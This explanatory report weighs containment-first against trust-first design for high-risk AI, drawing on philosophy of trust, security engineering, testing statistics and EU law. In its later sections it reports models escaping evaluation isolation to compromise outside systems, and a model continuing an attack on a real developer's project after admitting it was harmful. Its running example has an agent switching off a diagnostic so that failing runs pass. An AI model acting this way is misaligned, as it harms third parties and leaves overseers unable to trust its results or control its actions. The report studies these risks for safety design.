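# Containment and isolation as design principles for high-risk AI systems

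## High-risk AI and two starting points for its design

Containment and isolation are ways to limit the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do when it fails or misbehaves. Containment puts barriers around the system to keep the effects of a failure within a set boundary. For example, a company might let an AI assistant issue refunds only up to a fixed daily total. Isolation removes, or never creates, the connections through which the system and the outside world could affect each other, as when a laboratory trains an AI model on computers with no internet connection.

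Both techniques are part of a dispute over how to design AI systems whose failure could cause severe harm. Some people think a developer should show that such a system deserves trust before putting it to use. Others think the developer should assume that the system may misbehave, build it so that little depends on trusting it, and come to trust it, if at all, on the basis of its record. The dispute exists largely because nobody can yet predict everything a modern AI system will do by inspecting it.

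### Models, weights and agents

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. If a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, an engineer can find the line that computes it and correct it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, models, the central components of modern AI systems, learn tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. The data pass through layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, the model makes an attempt, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that later attempts are better. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned.

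The code that runs a finished model is fairly short, and it shows only how the computer combines the numbers. How the model responds to a request depends on the weights, and there are far too many for anyone to read as rules. Researchers can trace some of the patterns inside models but still understand their inner workings poorly. A developer who finds a fault in a model therefore can't use the payroll engineer's remedy, and usually trains the model further, then checks whether the fault has gone and whether a new one has appeared.

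So developers learn about a model mostly by trying it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software, or of how it tends to behave, such as whether it ignores an instruction that gets in the way of its task. Evaluations cover only situations that testers thought of, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results from before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Deployment means putting a model to real use. It is external when customers or the public use the model, and internal when the developer's own staff do.

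A model alone turns an input into an output, usually text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work through a task over many steps. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, identify this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when a model has tools, a small misreading that would once have produced a wrong sentence can alter data, change permissions or start an irreversible process.

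Designers can use the same arrangement because a model only produces requests, and the software around it determines whether they have any effect. "AI system" here means the model together with the surrounding software, tools and permissions.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties for a category of "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system falls into this category depends mostly on what people use it for. The category includes software that ranks job applicants, software that scores a person's creditworthiness, and AI that forms part of certain medical devices. An error in such a system can lead to someone being denied a job or a loan, or can harm their health.

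In its other sense, the phrase refers to systems capable of catastrophic harm. One example is OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a statement from September 2026, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top category in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No single threshold defines catastrophic harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's threshold for legal purposes is more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

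A system can easily be high-risk in one sense but not the other. A program that ranks job applicants can wrong thousands of people but cannot break into a power company's network. A model still in the laboratory might be able to do that, even though nobody has used it for any purpose on the Act's list. (The Act deals separately with the most capable general-purpose models, as posing "systemic risk".) The argument over trust and containment is mainly about systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and from here on "high-risk" alone refers to those systems.

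### Order and burden of proof

On the trust-first view, a developer must show that a system is trustworthy before deploying it, because some harms cannot be undone. A developer who lacks that evidence should wait. People who hold this view consider it a gamble to rely on a barrier around a system that nobody understands.

Containment-first design starts from the assumption that the AI may misbehave, even if it did well in tests. The developer limits what the system can access and change, and names the people responsible for it, so that misjudging the system does little harm. The developer may come to trust the system later, based on its record within those limits.

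Few people or organisations hold either view in a pure form. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains something close to a trust-first rule, under which OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. But safeguards around the model count towards reducing those risks. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, is close to the other view. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), DeBardeleben argues that an AI component has no career or professional standing to lose, so the institution using it has to build trust through controls around the system instead of assuming that the component is trustworthy. But DeBardeleben also wants a risk assessment first, because somebody has to decide how tight the limits should be, and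 good controls cannot make up for a badly underestimated risk.

Both camps want safe systems and would use tests and barriers, but they disagree about which comes first and what must be proved. A trust-first regulator keeps the system switched off until the developer proves that the model behaves safely. A containment-first regulator presumes the worst about the model and asks for proof that the barriers hold and that the damage still possible inside them is tolerable. When evidence about the model is thin, the containment-first regulator limits what the system may do, whereas the trust-first regulator delays its use.

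A developer can present either kind of proof in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can rely on how the model behaves or on how narrow the context is.

### An agent on a shared computer

An ordinary case, adapted from one DeBardeleben describes, illustrates the difference. A research group runs physics simulations on a supercomputer it shares with many other groups. The runs keep failing, and the group wants an agent to help.

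In the first case, the agent is allowed only to read logs, the files in which the machine records what happened. Its worst likely mistake is a wrong diagnosis, which a scientist can check against the same logs. A trust-first reviewer would test the agent on past failures with known causes and count how often it identifies the cause. A containment-first reviewer would give it an account that can only read those files. Because the risk is low, both would probably approve the same system.

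If the agent can also change the simulation's settings, it has some quick ways to reach its goal of finishing the run. It could loosen the tolerance, which sets how exact a calculation must be before the program accepts it. It could also switch off a diagnostic that checks whether a quantity such as energy stays constant, as the physics requires. Either change might let the run finish while hiding the fault that the scientists needed to see.

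The trust-first question is now whether the agent will leave the diagnostic alone when removing it is the fastest route to success. To answer it, testers have to offer the agent that shortcut in enough different forms for a good result to count as evidence. The containment-first question is whether anyone would notice the removal and could reverse it. A designer who asks this will try each change on a disposable copy, record it and require approval from someone other than the agent. A boundary alone would help little here, because a misleading result does its damage when scientists believe it, and the agent is useful only if its results leave the boundary.

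With permission to submit jobs, the agent can act directly on the shared machine, and one bad setting can now produce many bad runs. The agent can use up the group's allotted computing time, damage the checkpoints (saved states from which a run can restart) and, where permissions are loose, access data it should not. A trust-first reviewer now needs evidence about long chains of decisions that no person checks individually. A containment-first designer caps the agent's computing time, confines it to its own project space and keeps the means of stopping it out of its reach. If there is still little evidence about the agent, the reviewer withholds the permission, while the designer grants it under a low cap and monitors what the agent does.

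DeBardeleben concludes that any claim of trust has to grow with what the system can change and how hard the change is to undo. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar scale for agents in general, in which the software may carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person must confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones need verification through an independent channel. The supercomputer is a fairly easy case because the group can usually rerun a spoiled simulation, so starting under a low cap carries little risk. A low cap is much less reassuring where one permitted action could do permanent damage, and the demand for evidence beforehand is strongest there.

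### Training and internal use

AI models act on real computers before their public release. Much of the training of the most capable models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and has its weights adjusted to favour what scored well. When the tasks involve code or tools, the attempts are real actions. OpenAI uses isolated virtual computers for some training and evaluation tasks, and if that isolation fails, outsiders are exposed to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July 2026, models under internal evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

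A model in development may also be less safe than the version customers eventually get, because it may not have finished its safety and alignment training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. (Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.) A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists two further reasons OpenAI has given for strict controls on research. The first is that researchers sometimes run models on a larger scale than any customer would, in one case putting 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a hard question in the mathematics of fluid flow. The second is that training generates huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

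Internal deployment creates different risks because staff use the model for their daily work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks brought out unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Someone with trust-first leanings could argue that staff were using the system before anyone had the evidence to justify it.

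OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, and the main protections change from stage to stage. The table is based on the summary by 日本時事新聞. Classifiers are programs that flag or block dangerous requests and actions.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training, testing and use in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
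| Internal deployment | Staff work, outside the isolated environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

A rule that demands proof "before deployment" therefore has to specify which of these steps it means. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement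 learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI treats a full safety case at that point as a goal and does not yet expect to produce one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

It is hard to prove that a model is trustworthy during training, because its weights are still changing and its behaviour may change with them. A developer can instead offer evidence about the environment or evidence from other models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company did some of each in August 2026, tightening the isolation of its research computers and holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones. Holding back the run applies trust-first reasoning to training, although what a developer learns from a small run may not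 hold for the model a large run produces.

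## What it means to trust an AI system

The trust-first and containment-first views both depend on what "trust" means, and different fields use the word differently. Most philosophers treat trust as an attitude that one person takes towards another. Security engineers call a component trusted because of where it sits in a system, whatever anyone thinks of it. European policymakers have described an AI system as trustworthy when it and the people around it meet a list of requirements.

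### Reliance, betrayal and interests

People often rely on what they do not trust. Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will, which is why a person, unlike a clock, can betray us. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Reliance can continue after trust has gone, as when shoppers learn that somebody has poisoned food in a local shop but may have to keep buying there, now relying on the poisoner's fear of the security guards.

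By this standard, someone who hands work to an AI agent is relying on it, but to call that trust, we would need evidence that the model bears its users some good will. Friendly wording is poor evidence because training can produce it directly. Even good will would not be enough. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. An agent that disables a diagnostic to get a simulation finished has overstepped in much the same way.

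According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people means being vulnerable to them and relying on them to be competent and willing to do a particular thing. Trust also means leaving them some freedom. Past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person. If this is right, a designer who caps an agent's permissions and checks every change is replacing trust with these controls, as the containment-first view recommends.

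Baier's account has well-known difficulties. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The political scientist Russell Hardin instead treated trust as a judgement about what the other party stands to gain. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Hardin says he trusts you when he thinks it is in your interest to take his interests seriously, because you value the continuing relationship.

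This account fits the company that sells an AI system fairly well, since the company usually wants to keep its customers. It fits the model badly, because reinforcement learning trains a model to get a high score, and even if we treat a high score as the model's "interest", how well the score reflects what users want depends on how well its designers constructed it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's main objection to Hardin also matters for AI. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Motive matters even to an engineer who cares only about conduct, because it helps predict what someone will do when circumstances change. An agent that refrains from tampering with a diagnostic only when a check is likely to catch it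 could have the same test record as an agent that never tampers.

### Placing trust well

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which means trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Politicians and companies often talk about increasing public trust in AI, but she rejects more trust as a goal, for AI or anything else.

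Surveys are little help in understanding trust, as O'Neill explains in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Those numbers describe attitudes, which may not match the evidence. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine in the mistaken belief that it was more dangerous than measles. O'Neill mocks the inference that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. The popularity of an AI product is no better as evidence. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argues that what people do when they have no choice is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust, so even an employee's use of an AI assistant shows very little if their company has made it compulsory.

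O'Neill says that to place trust well, we need evidence of the other party's honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Testers can measure an AI system's competence and, within the situations they try, its reliability. Its honesty and motivation (if those words apply) are much harder to assess. Evidence about people has a similar gap, which O'Neill considers fundamental because untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness for their deception to succeed.

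O'Neill also observes that we don't need to trust where we have guarantees or proofs. A perfect barrier around an AI system would therefore remove the need to trust the system. But she adds that all guarantees are incomplete and that measures against betrayal ultimately rest on trust, since somebody has to audit the auditors. Likewise, a barrier reduces how much depends on the model, but the people outside it have to depend on whoever built the barrier, whoever maintains it and whoever is supposed to notice when it fails.

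### "Trusted" in computer security

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security of the system, while a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* gives the example of an intelligence employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted but not trustworthy.

This meaning of "trusted" is far from the everyday one. Suppose the research group with the shared supercomputer gives its agent an account that can only read logs. The operating system enforces that limit, so it is trusted, because a flaw in it could let the agent alter files. The agent is untrusted with respect to those files, because they stay safe whatever it does, provided the operating system works. If the group then lets the agent change files, the agent becomes trusted, even if everyone in the group thinks poorly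 of it.

In security, calling a component "trusted" means that the system is exposed if that component fails, whether or not it has earned trust in the everyday sense. Each trusted component is one more thing that engineers must get right and reviewers must examine, so good design has as few of them as possible. Engineers call the whole set the trusted computing base and try to keep it small and simple enough to check, though they can't eliminate it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recalls that Ken Thompson showed four decades ago that trust in software rests on layers nobody inspects, and that an attacker can plant unexpected behaviour in those layers.

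Whether an agent counts as trusted also depends on what needs protecting. An agent with read-only access is untrusted with respect to the files, because it cannot damage them. But if scientists act on its diagnosis without checking it, they are trusting the agent for the correctness of their work.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this way of thinking to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want to minimise trust in AI components by surrounding them with simpler guard systems, because testing, combined with engineers' limited understanding of the components, cannot provide very high confidence. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness perspective", which relies on careful training and examination of the AI component itself for assurance.

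Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, defined by how much "credit" a safety argument takes for the AI's good behaviour. At one end the argument takes none and has to succeed however the AI behaves, while at the other it takes full credit. Most real systems fall in between. A guard on a self-driving car, for instance, may itself need AI to see other vehicles. The notion of credit is useful because it replaces a vague question about attitude with a specific one. A reviewer can read the argument and identify which claims would no longer hold if the AI behaved badly.

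### The argument that AI can only be relied on

The ethicist Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that nobody can trust an AI system in the proper sense. On the accounts of trust he favours, the person trusting expects the other party to perform well and also to feel some good will or honour an obligation. An AI system cannot feel good will because it has no emotions, and it cannot honour obligations because it cannot bear responsibility for what it does. People can still predict that the system will work, but Ryan counts that as reliance, although some theorists call it rational trust.

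The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018). She holds that trust is a relationship between peers and that software is not a peer of the people who use it.

The starting point of Ryan's argument is the easiest part to reject. Some theorists hold that we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their motives. If they are right, we can trust an AI system, contrary to Ryan's conclusion. The usual answer is that, under such theories, trusting a friend is no different from relying on an alarm clock.

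The claim that AI systems lack good will is harder to assess. Alignment researchers routinely talk about a model's aims, and a model with stable aims that included its users' welfare would have something like good will, with or without emotions. But nobody can yet confirm such aims by inspecting the weights, and good will that cannot be detected is little help in deciding whether to deploy a system.

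The claim about responsibility has the firmest support. Dykstra points out that a colleague who approves a change to a system can answer questions about it, testify and face sanctions. When an AI agent approves the change, nobody is responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone, which is part of what DeBardeleben means by accountability asymmetry. Dykstra also notes a difference that matters even for plain reliance. People often say when they are unsure, and colleagues learn to read their hedges, but current AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

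So the argument succeeds if trust requires responsibility, which depends partly on how we choose to define "trust". A person who "trusts" a model and a person who merely "relies" on it might run the same tests and set the same limits. However trust is defined, Ryan and Bryson also have a practical worry that talk of trustworthy machines draws attention away from the people who build, sell and use them.

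Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) offer a reply that accepts all this. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, they argue that people trust an arrangement of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms that includes the AI system, rather than the system alone. A patient who accepts a diagnosis made with AI may be trusting the hospital, the doctor who reads the output and the regulator that approved the software. Each of these can have motives and duties, and each can face penalties. Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands persons through their relationships, and they want developers to build trust by working with communities over long periods. They also defend people who refuse, arguing that someone who has lived with surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system that complies with every rule.

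This reply seems right about who is responsible, but it does less to settle whether the system is safe. We trust people to do particular things. A hospital may have good reason to trust a developer to report faults promptly, but that is no reason to trust it to know how a model will behave in untested situations, since even an honest developer can be wrong about its own product. The reply also fits catastrophic risks poorly, because many of the people a failure could hurt have no relationship with the developer and no say in the arrangement. Baier defined trust as accepted vulnerability, and these people have not accepted their vulnerability to the developer.

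### The European guidelines and their critics

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, call trustworthiness a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI systems. Taken literally, this position puts trust first. The guidelines say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and they list seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency and accountability.

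The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, attacked the result in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and described it as a marketing story that industry had invented. He also complained that the final text had weakened the "red lines" he had worked on, which were uses of AI that Europe should ban.

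His conceptual objection applies more to the guidelines' title than to their content, since the group said that trustworthiness had to cover the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself. Even so, Amugongo and colleagues think that frameworks of this kind encourage developers to treat trust as a property they can engineer, measure and certify. They give the example of an explanation tool that satisfies a transparency requirement while its output means nothing to the person affected. O'Neill's distinction helps explain the problem, because a certificate based on such a tool could increase trust without giving anyone a better reason for it.

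Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that EU policy conflates the trustworthiness of an AI system with the acceptability of its risks. A regulator's decision about acceptable risk either allows a product on the market or keeps it off, whereas trust comes in degrees, changes with experience and differs between people. Software that ranks job applicants, which the Act classifies as high-risk, might meet every requirement while applicants still have sound reasons to distrust the employer using it.

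Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt find that EU policy conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks, which also matters for the dispute over containment. If "trustworthy" only means that the remaining risk is acceptable, then an erratic model inside a strong enough enclosure is trustworthy, because the enclosure lowers the risk. A containment-first designer would accept that result, but anyone who thinks developers must first prove something about the model itself needs a narrower definition.

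### What practitioners say they trust

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about AI that writes software or runs inside it. The interviewees worked in fields including telecommunications, defence, car manufacturing, banking, government and business software. Three research teams, in Sweden, Italy and the United States, conducted the interviews online, recorded nearly 20 hours of conversation and derived their categories from the transcripts.

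The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. This definition does not require good will, so a philosopher would probably call it reliability, although the last condition also rules out Baier's babysitter. One interviewee, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, described output that is right eight times out of ten, which is not good enough if nobody can tell which two answers are wrong.

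They differed on how to establish trustworthiness, and Bosch and colleagues sorted their answers into four approaches.

| Approach | What trust rests on | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | Measured results in real use | Feedback may come too late, or after a catastrophe |
| Engineering | Staged testing, review and risk analysis | Methods for AI are still under construction |
| Statistical | Errors that stay within agreed limits during operation | Customers struggle to define the limits |
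| Containment-based | The architecture around a model that nobody trusts | Extra components and complexity cost money |

The head of a national government's digital platform gave the clearest example of containment. His team requires other software to mask personal data before it reaches the model. About 94% of the development staff use generative AI daily although the organisation is still writing its policies, and Bosch and colleagues think containment makes this tolerable. A telecommunications architect wanted one AI system to write code and another to write the checks on it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own work. Another interviewee, from a company that modernises old software, said he doesn't trust AI at all and relies on human validation and quality gates.

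The study does not show that practitioners in general put their trust in the architecture. Containment was one of four approaches, and many organisations combined several. Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, and do not claim the sample is representative. It leans towards large organisations, technical staff and people willing to talk about their methods, and includes few people from legal or compliance departments. The research teams used AI to help summarise and code the interviews, treated the transcripts as the final authority, and reported no formal measure of how closely different coders agreed. They acknowledge that other researchers might have drawn different categories from the same material.

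The interviews also record what people said about their organisations, and nobody tested whether the barriers held. Few of the systems they discussed could cause the kind of catastrophe that makes a system high-risk in this report. Still, the study is good evidence that some experienced engineers already treat the model as untrusted and use it every day.

### Two test cases

People can trust an untrustworthy AI system or distrust a trustworthy one. Suppose the research group's agent has permission to change simulation settings. For a year its runs finish and the results look right, so the scientists trust it and stop reviewing its changes. But the agent is untrustworthy, because it has been switching off the energy diagnostic whenever a run was about to fail.

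The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which is rational given the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is actually trustworthy. The scientists' trust was not well-grounded. Whether it was justified depends on how much evidence they examined before they stopped checking, since a year of finished runs is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy when its goal was to finish runs. Under the security definition, the agent was trusted from the day it received the permission, and a reviewer could have seen that from the list of permissions before anything went wrong.

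Now suppose a second agent arrived last week and nobody has tested it, but it would never touch the diagnostic, however hard the task. This agent is trustworthy, at least in this respect, but the scientists are right not to trust it yet, because they cannot tell it apart from the first one. The parents who refused the MMR vaccine, by contrast, had good evidence available and did not follow it. The scientists' caution does mean that a good agent goes unused or does less than it could. That is a reason to pay for better tests, but it doesn't make the existing evidence any stronger.

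## Can trust be established before deployment?

On the trust-first view, the scientists should have found out what each agent was like before either one touched the shared supercomputer. For high-risk systems, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some failures would cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. A developer should not expose anyone to such harm without good evidence that the system is safe.
3. Developers can get such evidence before deployment.
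4. So they must get it before deployment.

If developers can't get the evidence, the argument's other premises still imply that they shouldn't deploy without it, and the argument becomes a case for not deploying high-risk systems at all. Weak evidence therefore doesn't refute the trust-first position, because its supporters can answer that developers should wait.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that deploying a system exposes people to its worst failures. Containment-first designers reject this assumption because they expect limits on the system to contain those failures.

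### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

Some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. The release of information is also irreversible in practice, because nobody can recall every copy of a model's stolen weights or of a published, working attack on widely used software. Irreversibility is less of a concern for many systems that are high-risk only in the EU AI Act's sense. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejected, and liability after the event can provide some of the protection.

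The duty not to expose people to risk is more open to argument, because delay also harms people. If a regulator holds back an effective medicine for two years, some patients die who would have lived. Likewise, a model that finds security flaws could help defenders fix them before criminals exploit them. But most of the people whom a catastrophic AI failure could hurt have no say in whether to take the risk, so a strong presumption against exposing them seems justified. That presumption can't require certainty, since no aircraft or power station could meet that standard.

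How good the evidence must be depends partly on what the public will tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss self-driving cars, which are naturally compared with human drivers. Road accidents kill about 35,000 people a year in the United States, but even a tenfold reduction might not be enough for the public. Herbert Diess, as chief executive of Volkswagen, said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the existing total of road deaths was about 3,200. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it is widely accepted that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

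### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Several dangerous industries already require proof of safety before use. An airliner, for example, must be certified before it carries passengers. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once across the working lives of all aircraft of that type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the permitted rate is about one such failure in a billion hours.

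Medicines came under similar rules after the sedative thalidomide, taken during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1962 the US Congress required manufacturers to show in controlled trials that a drug works, and to obtain approval before selling it. Nuclear operators need a licence before they start a reactor, and British regulators expect a safety case for it.

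These precedents are evidence against the objection that proof in advance is an impossible demand. Commercial aircraft are certified, and Bloomfield and Rushby think their safety record justifies the process. All three industries also monitor for problems after approval, because rare failures still appear in use.

But the precedents depend on kinds of knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. Aircraft engineers can explain why a wing will hold, and reactor designers can calculate how the core responds if a pump stops. Pharmacologists often understand a drug less well, but they can test it on the kind of patient who will take it, and it acts the same way outside the trial. AI developers poorly understand how a large model works internally, and the model may well behave differently in tests than in deployment.

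### Proof before marketing in European law

The EU AI Act requires companies to establish trust before deployment for systems it classifies as high-risk. Before a company puts such a system on the market, it must identify the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, check the quality of its data, and document the design. The system must also keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a check against all these requirements, and signs a declaration that the system complies.

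For most uses on the Act's list, such as ranking job applicants, the company performs this assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Under the amended Act, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, Europe's clearest trust-first rule for AI therefore does not yet apply.

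Separate duties have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs it must define in advance its criteria for acceptable systemic risk, assess the model against them with a margin for error, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

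A company's own assessment is a real decision point before a model is released, but the company writes the criteria, and safeguards around the model count towards meeting them. The assessment also doesn't cover every kind of use. OpenAI applies its assessment to models it has deployed externally, but to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

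### How much testing would be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby show why more testing alone could not establish that an airliner is safe. Their arithmetic applies to any system that must fail very rarely.

Suppose engineers run a system for *n* hours and see no failures. If they know nothing else about it, their best prediction is that it has about a one in two chance of running another *n* hours without failure. One way to reach this result is to treat every possible failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of a further *m* hours without failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n* and one in eleven when *m* is ten times *n*.

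To support a claim that a system fails only once in a billion hours, engineers would need to test it for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

Statisticians have a related shortcut called the rule of three. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. So after *n* trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

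If the research group gives its agent 1,000 test tasks and the agent never switches off the energy diagnostic, the group can be 95% confident that the agent would switch it off in fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000. For an agent that handles 20,000 tasks a year, that result is still consistent with up to 60 spoiled simulations a year. The group might accept that, because it can rerun a simulation. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a developer would want a bound closer to one in a billion tasks, which would take three billion trials without a failure.

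Drug regulators face the same limit. A trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a particular side effect cannot rule out that the drug causes it in one patient in 1,000.

AI developers can accumulate operating hours more easily than aircraft makers because copies of a model are cheap to run. A developer with 10,000 agents working around the clock would reach a billion agent-hours in a little over eleven years. By then it would have replaced the model many times, and the count restarts at zero with each retrained model because it is a new system.

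Testing is much better at comparing models than at establishing that one is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document reporting on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful evidence of improvement, but it cannot show that the remaining failures are rare or mild enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

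### When tests differ from use

The rule of three also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the system will meet in use. For AI agents this is often false. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, points out that tiny changes to an input can produce large changes in a model's output, and that opponents can search for such inputs. Conditions also drift after deployment, and some systems go on learning. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want any declaration that a system is safe enough to be conditional on continued checking.

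A test can measure the wrong thing even when it is run on the right subject. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real developer uninvolved in the test. AISI found no real-world harm but wanted to know why the model had done this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, cut it off just before the model submitted the code, and added statements that the developer was real and unconnected with the test. With about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. But when it resumed the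 task, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

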